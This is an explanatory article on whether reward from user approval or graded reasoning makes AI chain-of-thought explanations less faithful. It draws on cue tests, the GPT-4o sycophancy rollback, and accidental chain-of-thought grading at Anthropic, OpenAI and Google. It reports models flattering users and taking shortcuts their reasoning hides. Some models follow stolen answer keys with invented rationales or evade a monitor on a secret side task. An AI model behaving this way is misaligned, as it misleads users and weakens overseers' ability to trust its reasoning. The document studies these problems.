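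Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, but used a newer Llama model and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where they found milder truncation. Their results still make it hard to treat Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of RLHF.

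The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to faithfulness in one respect. Wen and colleagues' models learned to persuade when the reward model could not check their claims, and no reward model can check a model's account of how it reached its answer. This is only an analogy, though, because the study measured whether answers were right, not whether explanations were faithful.

### Instruction tuning can help or hurt

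Some comparisons find no consistent harm. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models that had only learned to predict text and 41 instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to respond to users. That training often includes learning from human preferences, but it also includes imitating good responses.

The researchers inserted a random word into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In one case, a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to decide whether he was outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" made Qwen2.5-72B switch from undecided to yes, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

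Instruction-tuned models gave more faithful explanations than text-prediction models on a set of common-sense questions, but less faithful ones on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Much of this difference seems to come from length, because a longer explanation mentions more words, including some that had no effect on the answer. Larger models were consistently more faithful. Siegel and colleagues point out that on these tasks, the reasons people find plausible are often the ones that lead to the right answer, so a model has little reason to leave them out. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Ferreira and colleagues, in whose experiments an explanation could score better by leaving out a forbidden reason.

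### How far the results extend

The models trained in these experiments are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. A stronger model can solve more algebra problems by itself, so it has less to gain from copying. In Math Book, the 3B model became more dependent on the solution than the 8B model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Neither Young's comparison nor Siegel and colleagues' suggests that larger models are less faithful, but neither isolates the effect of preference training.

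Absolute acknowledgment rates are hard to interpret because the cues are artificial. A professor's opinion planted in a prompt is easy for a model to mention, but an ordinary influence, such as the wording of a question, may be hard for it to identify. High rates on these tests could therefore overstate how faithful explanations are in normal use. Changes in the same model's rate on the same cue are more informative, so Ferreira and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than its size suggests.

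The instruction not to use the cue is a more serious limit, because when the researchers removed it in Math Book, the penalty for admitting to using the cue disappeared. Their results therefore don't show that preference training makes models hide influences in general. But developers do tell models to avoid stereotypes or ignore certain information, and breaking some of these instructions would help a model give answers that raters like. In those cases, preference training can reward the model for breaking the instruction, as long as its explanation doesn't mention it.

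## What happened when laboratories trained on user approval or graded reasoning

Commercial models are much larger than those in these experiments, and they are trained on many reward signals at once. Laboratories rarely publish a matching model trained without one of those signals, so outsiders usually can't tell what effect any single signal had. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described training in which user approval, or a grader that read the chain of thought, may have changed a model in ways they did not intend.

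### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

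OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one's is 0.7 + 0.2w. Training favours the frank answer when w is below 0.25 and the flattering one when w is above 0.25.

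Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without it. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward was based on much the same signals, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the reward had made the model too eager to please.

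Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode is good evidence that approval can influence the decision to release a model as well as its training. It is less clear that commercial incentives favour flattery in the long run, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback. But flattery is easy to notice, while users would have little reason to complain about an explanation that leaves out the real reason for an answer, because it looks normal.

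### Do users prefer flattering answers?

A controlled study supports OpenAI's view that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

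Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, they rated quality about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more willing to return to the model with similar questions. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and honesty. Yet afterwards they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

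The experiments had no neutral condition, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. A neutral condition would have been difficult to create because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The study found that 11 existing models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but it did not train a model on the ratings or compare the models before and after preference training. The researchers think that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their ratings make this plausible, and the GPT-4o update is an example, but the study does not isolate the cause.

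Participants did not seem to notice that the sycophantic model was biased in their favour. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies about equally objective, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". Users gave the sycophantic replies higher ratings even though those replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

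### From flattering answers to unfaithful explanations

Neither the GPT-4o episode nor the study of flattery measured whether explanations were faithful. A sycophantic model could in principle explain itself faithfully, by saying that it was taking the user's side because the user seemed to want support, and a model that disagreed with the user could invent its reasons.

Sycophancy and unfaithfulness are still connected. Many cue tests use a user's suggested answer as the cue, and a sycophantic model follows such cues too often. If training on approval made a model follow users' preferences twice as often, and its reasoning mentioned this at the same rate as before, the number of answers influenced by an unmentioned preference would also double.

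This would be worse if the model also became less likely to admit that it was agreeing only to please users. Probably few users would give a thumbs-up to a reply that admitted this, but OpenAI has not reported how the update affected such admissions. The episode is therefore direct evidence that training on user approval can distort the content of answers, but only indirect evidence about explanations.

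### Anthropic's exposed chains of thought

Users usually rate the answer they see. In reinforcement learning, laboratories also use automatic graders, which can be ordinary programs, reward models or other language models. Some laboratories have tried, not always successfully, to hide the chain of thought from graders so that a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let graders see chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, technology and mathematics problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

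The graders mainly judged how well the model did these tasks, but in some cases they included preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models. The incident is unusually relevant to approval because a model built to predict preferences scored text that included the chain of thought. Anthropic says this would have put some pressure on the reasoning, but that it does not know whether the effect on Mythos Preview was significant.

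In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's chains of thought on mathematics problems with paraphrases, and it solved the problems just as well. This suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. In another test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. The exposed chains of thought may have contributed, but so may the model's greater general ability.

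Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. For Mythos Preview, it claims only that if the chain of thought doesn't discuss a topic, the model probably isn't reasoning about it through a long series of steps. This is reassuring about complicated plans, which need such steps, but much less so about the influences in cue tests, because a model can follow a professor's opinion with almost no reasoning.

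Anthropic's update also includes an example of a convincing answer earning an undeserved reward. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe, but it did not reliably detect one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. Rewarding this behavior would teach a model to persuade, though Anthropic does not say how often it happens in training.

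### Redwood Research's criticism

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). One was the error behind the 8% figure. An earlier error exposed a much smaller number of chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders also saw chains of thought from Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

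Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received could have revealed the most recent error. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 random examples would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The earlier error would have been much harder to find this way. Redwood says it affected less than 0.01% of samples, so a check of 100 would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching it.

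An automatic test could catch rarer errors by changing only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changed. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken someone a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of weeks of work. Redwood acknowledges that these are outsiders' guesses. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading chains of thought.

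Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's procedures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he suspects that most of the pressure on Claude's reasoning comes from sources other than these errors. Claude models do not distinguish sharply between their chain of thought and their final output, so rewards for good-looking output could also make their reasoning less candid, even when no grader reads it.

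### Why OpenAI found no clear loss

OpenAI disclosed a similar error in May 2026. It had built a system to detect whether graders could see chains of thought, and a scan of earlier training runs found some cases in which they could. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The graders were language models that scored transcripts of the model's work, and these scores helped determine the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts.

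OpenAI concluded from three main pieces of evidence that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who assessed them in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (RL is reinforcement learning).

Seeing the chain of thought made no measurable difference to the graders' judgments. OpenAI found that graders that could see it agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it, but had slightly different instructions, agreed with each other.

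Secondly, the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The score, from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures how well an observer can detect aspects of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

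OpenAI deliberately put pressure on chains of thought in several experiments, but the pressure was not enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect on the grader, but not a small one that matters over a long training run. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so comparing them could easily miss a 1% effect from seeing the chain of thought.

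Even a 1% effect can involve a lot of training, because laboratories train on an enormous amount of text. Redwood supposes, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were exposed and the chain of thought affected the grader's score in 1% of those cases, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. Most published experiments on how quickly such pressure changes a chain of thought use less training than this.

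Training could also suppress something too rare to affect the monitorability score. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions a harmful goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and a grader that penalizes each mention. Since 1.5% of transcripts were affected, that would be 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed anything of this kind at about 3%.

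In this hypothetical case, a monitor might still catch the model attempting something harmful, because the model would probably need to write down its plan. Its chain of thought would be faithful about the steps but not about the motive. A stable monitorability score therefore doesn't show that a model's chain of thought includes everything that influences its answers.

Accepting the evidence also requires trusting OpenAI. Redwood says that OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but that some claims still rest on evidence the company did not share. A reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

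### Google's small training run

Google reported a much clearer effect in October 2026. It had trained a model with a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking), and had accidentally applied the penalty to the chain of thought as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google discusses the result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

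| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the chain of thought | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the chain of thought did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, but it was probably taking more. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Most of this increase came from the model mentioning shortcuts less often rather than taking more of them.

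On the same assumption, shortcuts that the model did mention became only about 10% less common, while its use of related terms fell by 61%. The model may have mentioned shortcuts more briefly or vaguely, or it may have stopped using such terms when it was only considering a shortcut. In either case, counting words would have exaggerated how much it was concealing.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the chain of thought. The model in that run mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the chain of thought, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the fall in mentions in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts, which might have happened anyway, since models often find more shortcuts as they train for reward.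 Other differences between the two runs could also have played some part.

### Why the OpenAI and Google results differ

Google's run probably put much more pressure on the chain of thought than OpenAI's did. A grader that penalizes shortcuts has reason to look for admissions of them, and a shortcut is easy to spot when the chain of thought openly describes it. OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the chain of thought, so hiding something there would have done little to raise a model's score.

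The effect also depends on the share of responses exposed to the penalty. In the invented exam example, with β at 0.1, a penalty of half a point multiplied the odds of leaving out an admission by about 148. If the penalty applied to a random 1.5% of responses, it would average only 0.0075 points and raise those odds by about 8%. But if the exposure is concentrated in certain tasks, as in Anthropic's training, every response to those tasks can face the full penalty. The main uncertainty is then whether the model also becomes less candid on other tasks.

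Training length could work in the other direction, because Google's run was small, while the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking was so large that even weak pressure on a small part of it might have added up. OpenAI's deliberate experiments are some evidence against this, but they tested only certain properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research suggests that other properties, such as rare mentions of bad intentions, might change at a different speed.

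The laboratories also measured different things. Google counted instances of the behaviour that the penalty targeted and checked whether the model mentioned it. OpenAI relied largely on a general score, which could stay the same while the model became less open about one subject. The models may differ too. Vincent Cheng points out that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. A model with more control might adapt more quickly to the same penalty, although nobody seems to have tested this.

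### A penalty is not a preference

Google's result shows that pressure on a chain of thought can make it less faithful, but the pressure did not come from users' preferences. The penalty targeted misconduct, and the model's admission helped the grader detect it, so leaving out the admission was a direct way to avoid losing reward. Users who like clear and pleasant text have no such rule against admissions. In about a third of comparisons, even GPT-4o, judging for Chua and Evans, preferred the response that mentioned the cue.

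User preferences could have the same effect as a penalty when the true reason for an answer is unflattering, such as when a model agrees with a user only to please them. But thumbs-up ratings apply to the whole response, so this pressure would probably be weaker than a penalty for a particular fault.

Anthropic's training may be the nearest real example of approval applied directly to reasoning, because an error let preference models see some of the models' chains of thought. A commenter on Redwood Research's post wondered whether the models have more control over their reasoning in software engineering than in the kinds of task the error affected. Anthropic could run cue tests on office tasks, where graders saw the reasoning, and on coding tasks, where they did not. If the model acknowledged the cues less often on office tasks, that would suggest the graders had made it less candid, though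 the two kinds of task differ in other ways. Retraining a small model with and without the error would give a clearer answer.

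## What companies show users of a model's reasoning, and why

A laboratory that keeps graders from seeing the chain of thought still has to decide whether to show it to customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show a summary at most, while DeepSeek shows the chain of thought itself. A company can change what it shows without retraining the model that produces the answers, so commercial incentives could affect this choice quickly and cheaply.

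### How the displays changed

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and hid its chain of thought, showing users a model-written summary instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes full chains of thought for a few difficult problems, but OpenAI said it would not show them in ordinary use. It acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages and said it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also charged developers for every token of hidden reasoning, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

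DeepSeek took the opposite approach with R1 in January 2025, telling developers that they could view the chain of thought, show it to their own users and train other models on it (distillation). In February, OpenAI started showing longer summaries for its o3-mini model. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) notes that this followed R1's release, and *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (TechTalks, 2025) presents it as a response to competition. The timing fits that explanation. OpenAI still did not release the chain of thought itself, though Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (Mezha.Media, 2025), called the new display a big step closer to it.

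When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the model's raw thinking. It gave trust as one reason, since users who can watch Claude think can more easily understand and check its answers. With the Claude 4 models a few months later, Anthropic switched to summaries. According to its developer guide, *Extended thinking*, those who needed the full text could ask the sales team for it.

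Google made a similar change to Gemini in May 2025. It began showing summaries instead of raw reasoning in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts. Google had already removed the raw reasoning from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. It now began returning summaries through the API too, so developers who used only the API could see more than before.

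### What each company returns in 2026

The companies' own guides for developers describe their current practice:

| Company and date of guide | Chain of thought | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not available | On request |
| DeepSeek, August 2026 | Returned in a separate field | Not offered in place of the chain of thought |
| Google, September 2026 | Not available | On request |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Not available | On request for the newest models |

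OpenAI warns in *Reasoning models* that developers may have to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported that o3 returned no summary for more than 90% of requests that asked for a detailed one. A reply describing OpenAI's internal position called this expected under some conditions, especially when the request let the model use tools.

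Anthropic's display has become the most restrictive of the four. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and it no longer mentions asking the sales team for access. On Anthropic's newest models, the field for the model's thinking is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. The company says the main benefit of leaving it empty is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Developers still pay for the full reasoning, as they do at OpenAI and Google.

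The wording of these guides can mislead customers about what they are reading. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says Agent Studio users can view "the full thinking process", but later describes what they see as a summary. Of these guides, only DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* offers the chain of thought itself, which may still be unfaithful, as R1's results on cue tests show.

### Why companies hide the reasoning

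One reason companies don't show a model's full chain of thought is to stop rivals from copying the model. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons in 2024, and there is good evidence that chains of thought are worth copying. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama to imitate R1's, and Bhambri and colleagues found that small models usually improved more when trained on R1's chains of thought than on summaries of them. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse but doesn't specify what kind. However, its newest models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer when asked, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". This fits a concern about copying, although the label could cover other kinds of misuse.

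Companies' desire to prevent copying is unrelated to what users like to read. A company with only that motive would want a summary that told users as much as possible without being useful for training a rival model. The summary could still be less informative, since details that help a user check the reasoning may also help a rival imitate it.

Readability is the motive most closely tied to user preference. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google, defended the change in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. He wrote that very few Gemini app users read the model's thoughts or ever would, and that summaries gave them a better product. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that most users can't make sense of the raw text. He said R1 wrote 30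 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. In his group's experiment, described earlier, readers found R1's chains of thought much more tiring than summaries of them.

Kambhampati compares a summary to the explanation of a teacher, who may solve a new problem with many false starts and then explain the solution in whatever way helps students most. Students can usually do without the false starts, but a user who wants to know whether a model relied on a professor's opinion needs the explanation to mention it if it did, even if the explanation reads better without it.

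Companies may also want to hide text that is unsafe or embarrassing. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one that might not follow its rules for what the model says. Kambhampati suggests, in what he calls a cynical explanation, that OpenAI may have realised people would notice how incoherent the text was. The companies have published little about how often their models' reasoning contains such text, so outsiders can't judge how much this motive matters.

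OpenAI's remaining reason for hiding the chain of thought concerns faithfulness directly. The company hoped to monitor the hidden text for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. OpenAI wrote that for this to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. Hiding the text removes the reason OpenAI would otherwise have to make it polite and presentable for customers.

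The argument is sound but limited. Users' ratings put no direct pressure on text that users never see. A company could show the chain of thought and still keep it out of training, but it would have to ignore any ratings from people who had read it. Hiding the chain of thought makes it easier to keep out of training, but the grading errors at OpenAI and Anthropic show that hiding it is not always enough.

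It is less clear how strictly OpenAI followed its own rule. In the safety section of the same 2024 announcement, it said it had integrated its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought and taught the model to reason about its safety rules. This seems to conflict with leaving policy compliance out. Both statements could be true if OpenAI taught the model to think about the rules without penalising thoughts that broke them, or if the rule described a plan for later models. OpenAI did not explain the difference there.

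If the separation works, the hidden text is more likely to be faithful, but the customer reads the summary instead. A chain of thought has to help the model solve problems, which limits how far a company can polish it, but a company can make a summary as pleasant as it likes without making the model worse at its job. Kilpatrick called Gemini's summaries "purely cosmetic" because they do not affect the model's performance, and Anthropic says that a second model writes its summaries and the thinking model never receives them.

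User preferences could also influence the hidden reasoning through the summary. If a company trains its main model on thumbs-up ratings from people who have read both the answer and the summary, reasoning that produces an attractive summary would earn more reward, even though no user or grader had read the reasoning. This effect would probably be weak, and no company has reported testing for it.

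### Developers who wanted the reasoning back

Some customers objected to the summaries. After Google's change, one developer in the thread *Massive Regression* wrote that the summaries could basically be reduced to "I am thinking…" and that R1 was now more valuable than Gemini. Others threatened to switch models or reconsider their subscriptions. One said that the raw text had helped enormously in tuning programs that carry out a series of tasks.

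Google's team acknowledged in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. Kilpatrick said that Google could explore restoring the raw reasoning in AI Studio, and that he could imagine such access becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models did more of their work in the reasoning steps. More than a year later, Google still returns only summaries through its API, and it advises developers to study them when a model gives an unexpected response.

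People who post in such a thread are likely to be the most annoyed, so the thread doesn't show how many customers cared or how many left. The events suggest that customer pressure can get AI companies to show more detail, as it may have done with o3-mini, but that it has not outweighed their reasons for hiding the raw text. Businesses that want to use the strongest models may have little choice. VentureBeat described them as choosing between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one.

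It is harder to say whether these customers reward faithfulness or only access. The best evidence that they reward faithfulness comes from debugging. The TechTalks writer found o1 slightly better than R1 at handling messy web data, but preferred R1 for real applications because its chain of thought was visible. When one experiment failed, R1's chain of thought helped trace the fault to the component that fetched the data rather than the model. o1 gave a wrong answer and only a vague account of its reasoning.

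Developers who debug with a model's chain of thought can test its explanation against outside evidence that ordinary raters lack. If the chain of thought identifies the wrong cause, the repair fails and the developer loses time. Customers who often debug this way should come to prefer models whose reasoning leads them to real faults, which gives companies that sell to developers a commercial reason to care about accuracy.

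Developers have only a partial incentive to want faithful explanations, though. They can spot faulty data quoted in a chain of thought even if it misreports how the model used the data. They also tend to look for explanations when something goes wrong, so they may never check an acceptable answer that the model gave for a hidden reason.

One developer in the Google thread asked for something closer to faithfulness. The developer found the chain of thought more honest than the final answer because it pointed out flaws in the submitted work, while the answer praised the user and avoided the problem. This fits the evidence on sycophancy. But the developer could not check whether the criticism had affected the answer, and may have taken bluntness as a sign of honesty. Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers are poor at judging such influences.

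Another user in the thread missed the "incredibly satisfying" feeling of thinking together with the model. An invented chain of thought could provide that feeling just as well. These developers were asking for the text, and its faithfulness mattered to them mainly where misleading text would have wasted their time. A customer who wanted faithfulness for its own sake would also ask for evidence of it, such as acknowledgment rates on cue tests, before trusting the text.

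Some customers prefer summaries. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, a June 2026 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News about Anthropic's programming tool, one user said they had never found the entire reasoning chain particularly useful at work. But another reported that Claude had put a new feature in a separate and needlessly complex module. When asked why, Claude said that this would let the team deploy and test the feature independently. After much more questioning, it said that a recent line in the project's instructions had led it to treat the existing module as old code that it was not allowed to extend.

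The developer thought the team would have caught this immediately if they could have read the chain of thought. That is plausible, but it is one person's account, and the second explanation also came from the model. That explanation is more credible than the first because the line really was in the instructions. The first was a reasonable engineering argument, and a less patient team might have accepted it.

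### What the final answer leaves out

Studies of models with downloadable weights give some idea of what users miss when they cannot read the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, applied a similar keyword search to 10,506 responses in which the 12 models from *Lie to Me* chose the wrong option that a hint favoured.

| Where words linked to the hint appeared | Share of responses |
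|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would find a mention of the hint in about 33% of these responses, compared with about 88% for someone who could also read the chains of thought.

Most of the difference comes from answers that gave no reasons. In one example, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning identified A as the correct answer to an anatomy question, mentioned that the supposed answer key listed C, and settled on C. Its final answer was just the letter C. Such an answer gives the user no explanation, rather than a misleading one. Some of the search terms were also ordinary words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

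In Young's study, answers left out the hint more often when it came from a stolen answer key (62.7%) than when it was a professor's opinion (38.7%). Young suggests that models are under pressure to hide unethical influences, but the results for individual models make this doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in 95.9% of responses that followed the stolen key and 94.4% of those that followed the professor. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the rate was higher for the professor (97.6%) than for the stolen key (92.7%). Both models seem to leave the hint out of their answers almost every time, whatever its source. The overall difference may partly reflect which models followed which hints.

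A smaller number of answers were misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, R1's chain of thought gave a medical reason for option B, but the answer in the stolen key was D. R1 chose D, and the explanation it showed the user was that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. This argument did not appear in its chain of thought. Step-3.5-Flash's answer to the same question was vaguer. It justified D "according to the given information" without disclosing that the information came from unauthorised access to an answer key. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its chain of thought that, to avoid confusion, it would not state that option D was false.

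Young identified these patterns by reading about 60 cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Young suggests that outcome-based training may teach models to present their answers cleanly, but the study did not compare models before and after training, so this remains a hypothesis. All 12 models make their chains of thought available, yet the share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Making the reasoning available therefore does not by itself make the final answer more candid.

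The study did not include reasoning summaries or commercial models that hide their reasoning, but its figures show why the quality of a summary matters. Let s be the share of mentions found only in the chain of thought that a summary would keep. The share of responses in which a user could learn about the hint from the answer and summary together is then about

33% + 55% × s.

A summary that kept every mention of the hint would bring this to 88%, and one that kept half would bring it to about 61%. A summary that dropped them all would tell the user no more about the hint than the answer alone does, even if it described every other step accurately. Users of commercial models normally cannot work out what share of the mentions a summary keeps, because they do not have the chain of thought to compare it with.

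### Do companies design the display to please users?

Research on simulated travel and dating websites suggests that a company could gain from showing users its effort, whether or not the display is accurate. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton tested versions of these sites that showed the work supposedly going on during the wait, such as which airlines were being searched. People sometimes preferred a slower site that showed its work to one that gave identical results instantly. They thought the slower site had made more effort for them and felt inclined to reciprocate.

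This is only an analogy. A list of airlines is simpler than a chain of thought, and the experiments did not involve language models or test whether people cared if the display was true. But reasoning models also make users wait, and a stream of apparent thoughts could make the wait feel worthwhile. In the post quoted by Mezha.Media, Brown recalled that when OpenAI briefed people before o1's release, watching the chain of thought live was usually what convinced them that the model was important. OpenAI still hid it, so the appeal of visible reasoning did not determine what the company showed users.

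The companies' sample summaries also sound more personal than a technical record needs to. In Google Cloud's example, where the model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, the summary mentions a "gut" preference for factoring and includes a "Bingo!" when the model finds the numbers. OpenAI's example, for a question about the capital of France, includes the idea of adding a hint of Paris's charm, but the answer only names the city. Readers can't tell whether these phrases come from the underlying chains of thought or whether the model that wrote the summary added them.

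Public evidence that companies tune these displays for user satisfaction is thin. Kilpatrick's comments show that user experience influenced Google's decision to use summaries in its app, but not that Google chose summaries because they were pleasant, at the expense of accuracy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published evidence of making that trade-off. Fear of copying could explain much of what the companies have done, even if they had no interest in pleasing users with the display.

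The companies probably have records that could settle the question:

- the instructions they give to the model that writes the summaries, and any ratings they use to train it
- results of A/B tests that compare different displays, including user ratings and how many users return
- cue tests that check both the chain of thought and its summary for an acknowledgment
- the reasons for choosing one display over another.

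Suppose one version of the summary keeps 80% of the chain of thought's references to a cue and another keeps 50%, but users rate the second slightly higher. If a company knew both results and released the second version, that would be direct evidence that it put satisfaction ahead of faithfulness. If it had measured only the ratings, it could have made the same choice without knowing that the second version omitted more of the references.

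## What laboratories can do, and how well it has worked

The simplest way to keep approval from distorting the chain of thought is not to score it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described it as an error when a grader or a penalty was applied to their models' reasoning. The best evidence for this rule comes from Google's two small runs, because mentions of shortcuts fell only in the run that exposed the chain of thought to the penalty. Leaving the reasoning unscored preserves a way to notice cheating but gives up a chance to train it away, because a grader that sees only the answer may reward it even if the model wrote out a plan to cheat.

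### Keeping approval away from the reasoning

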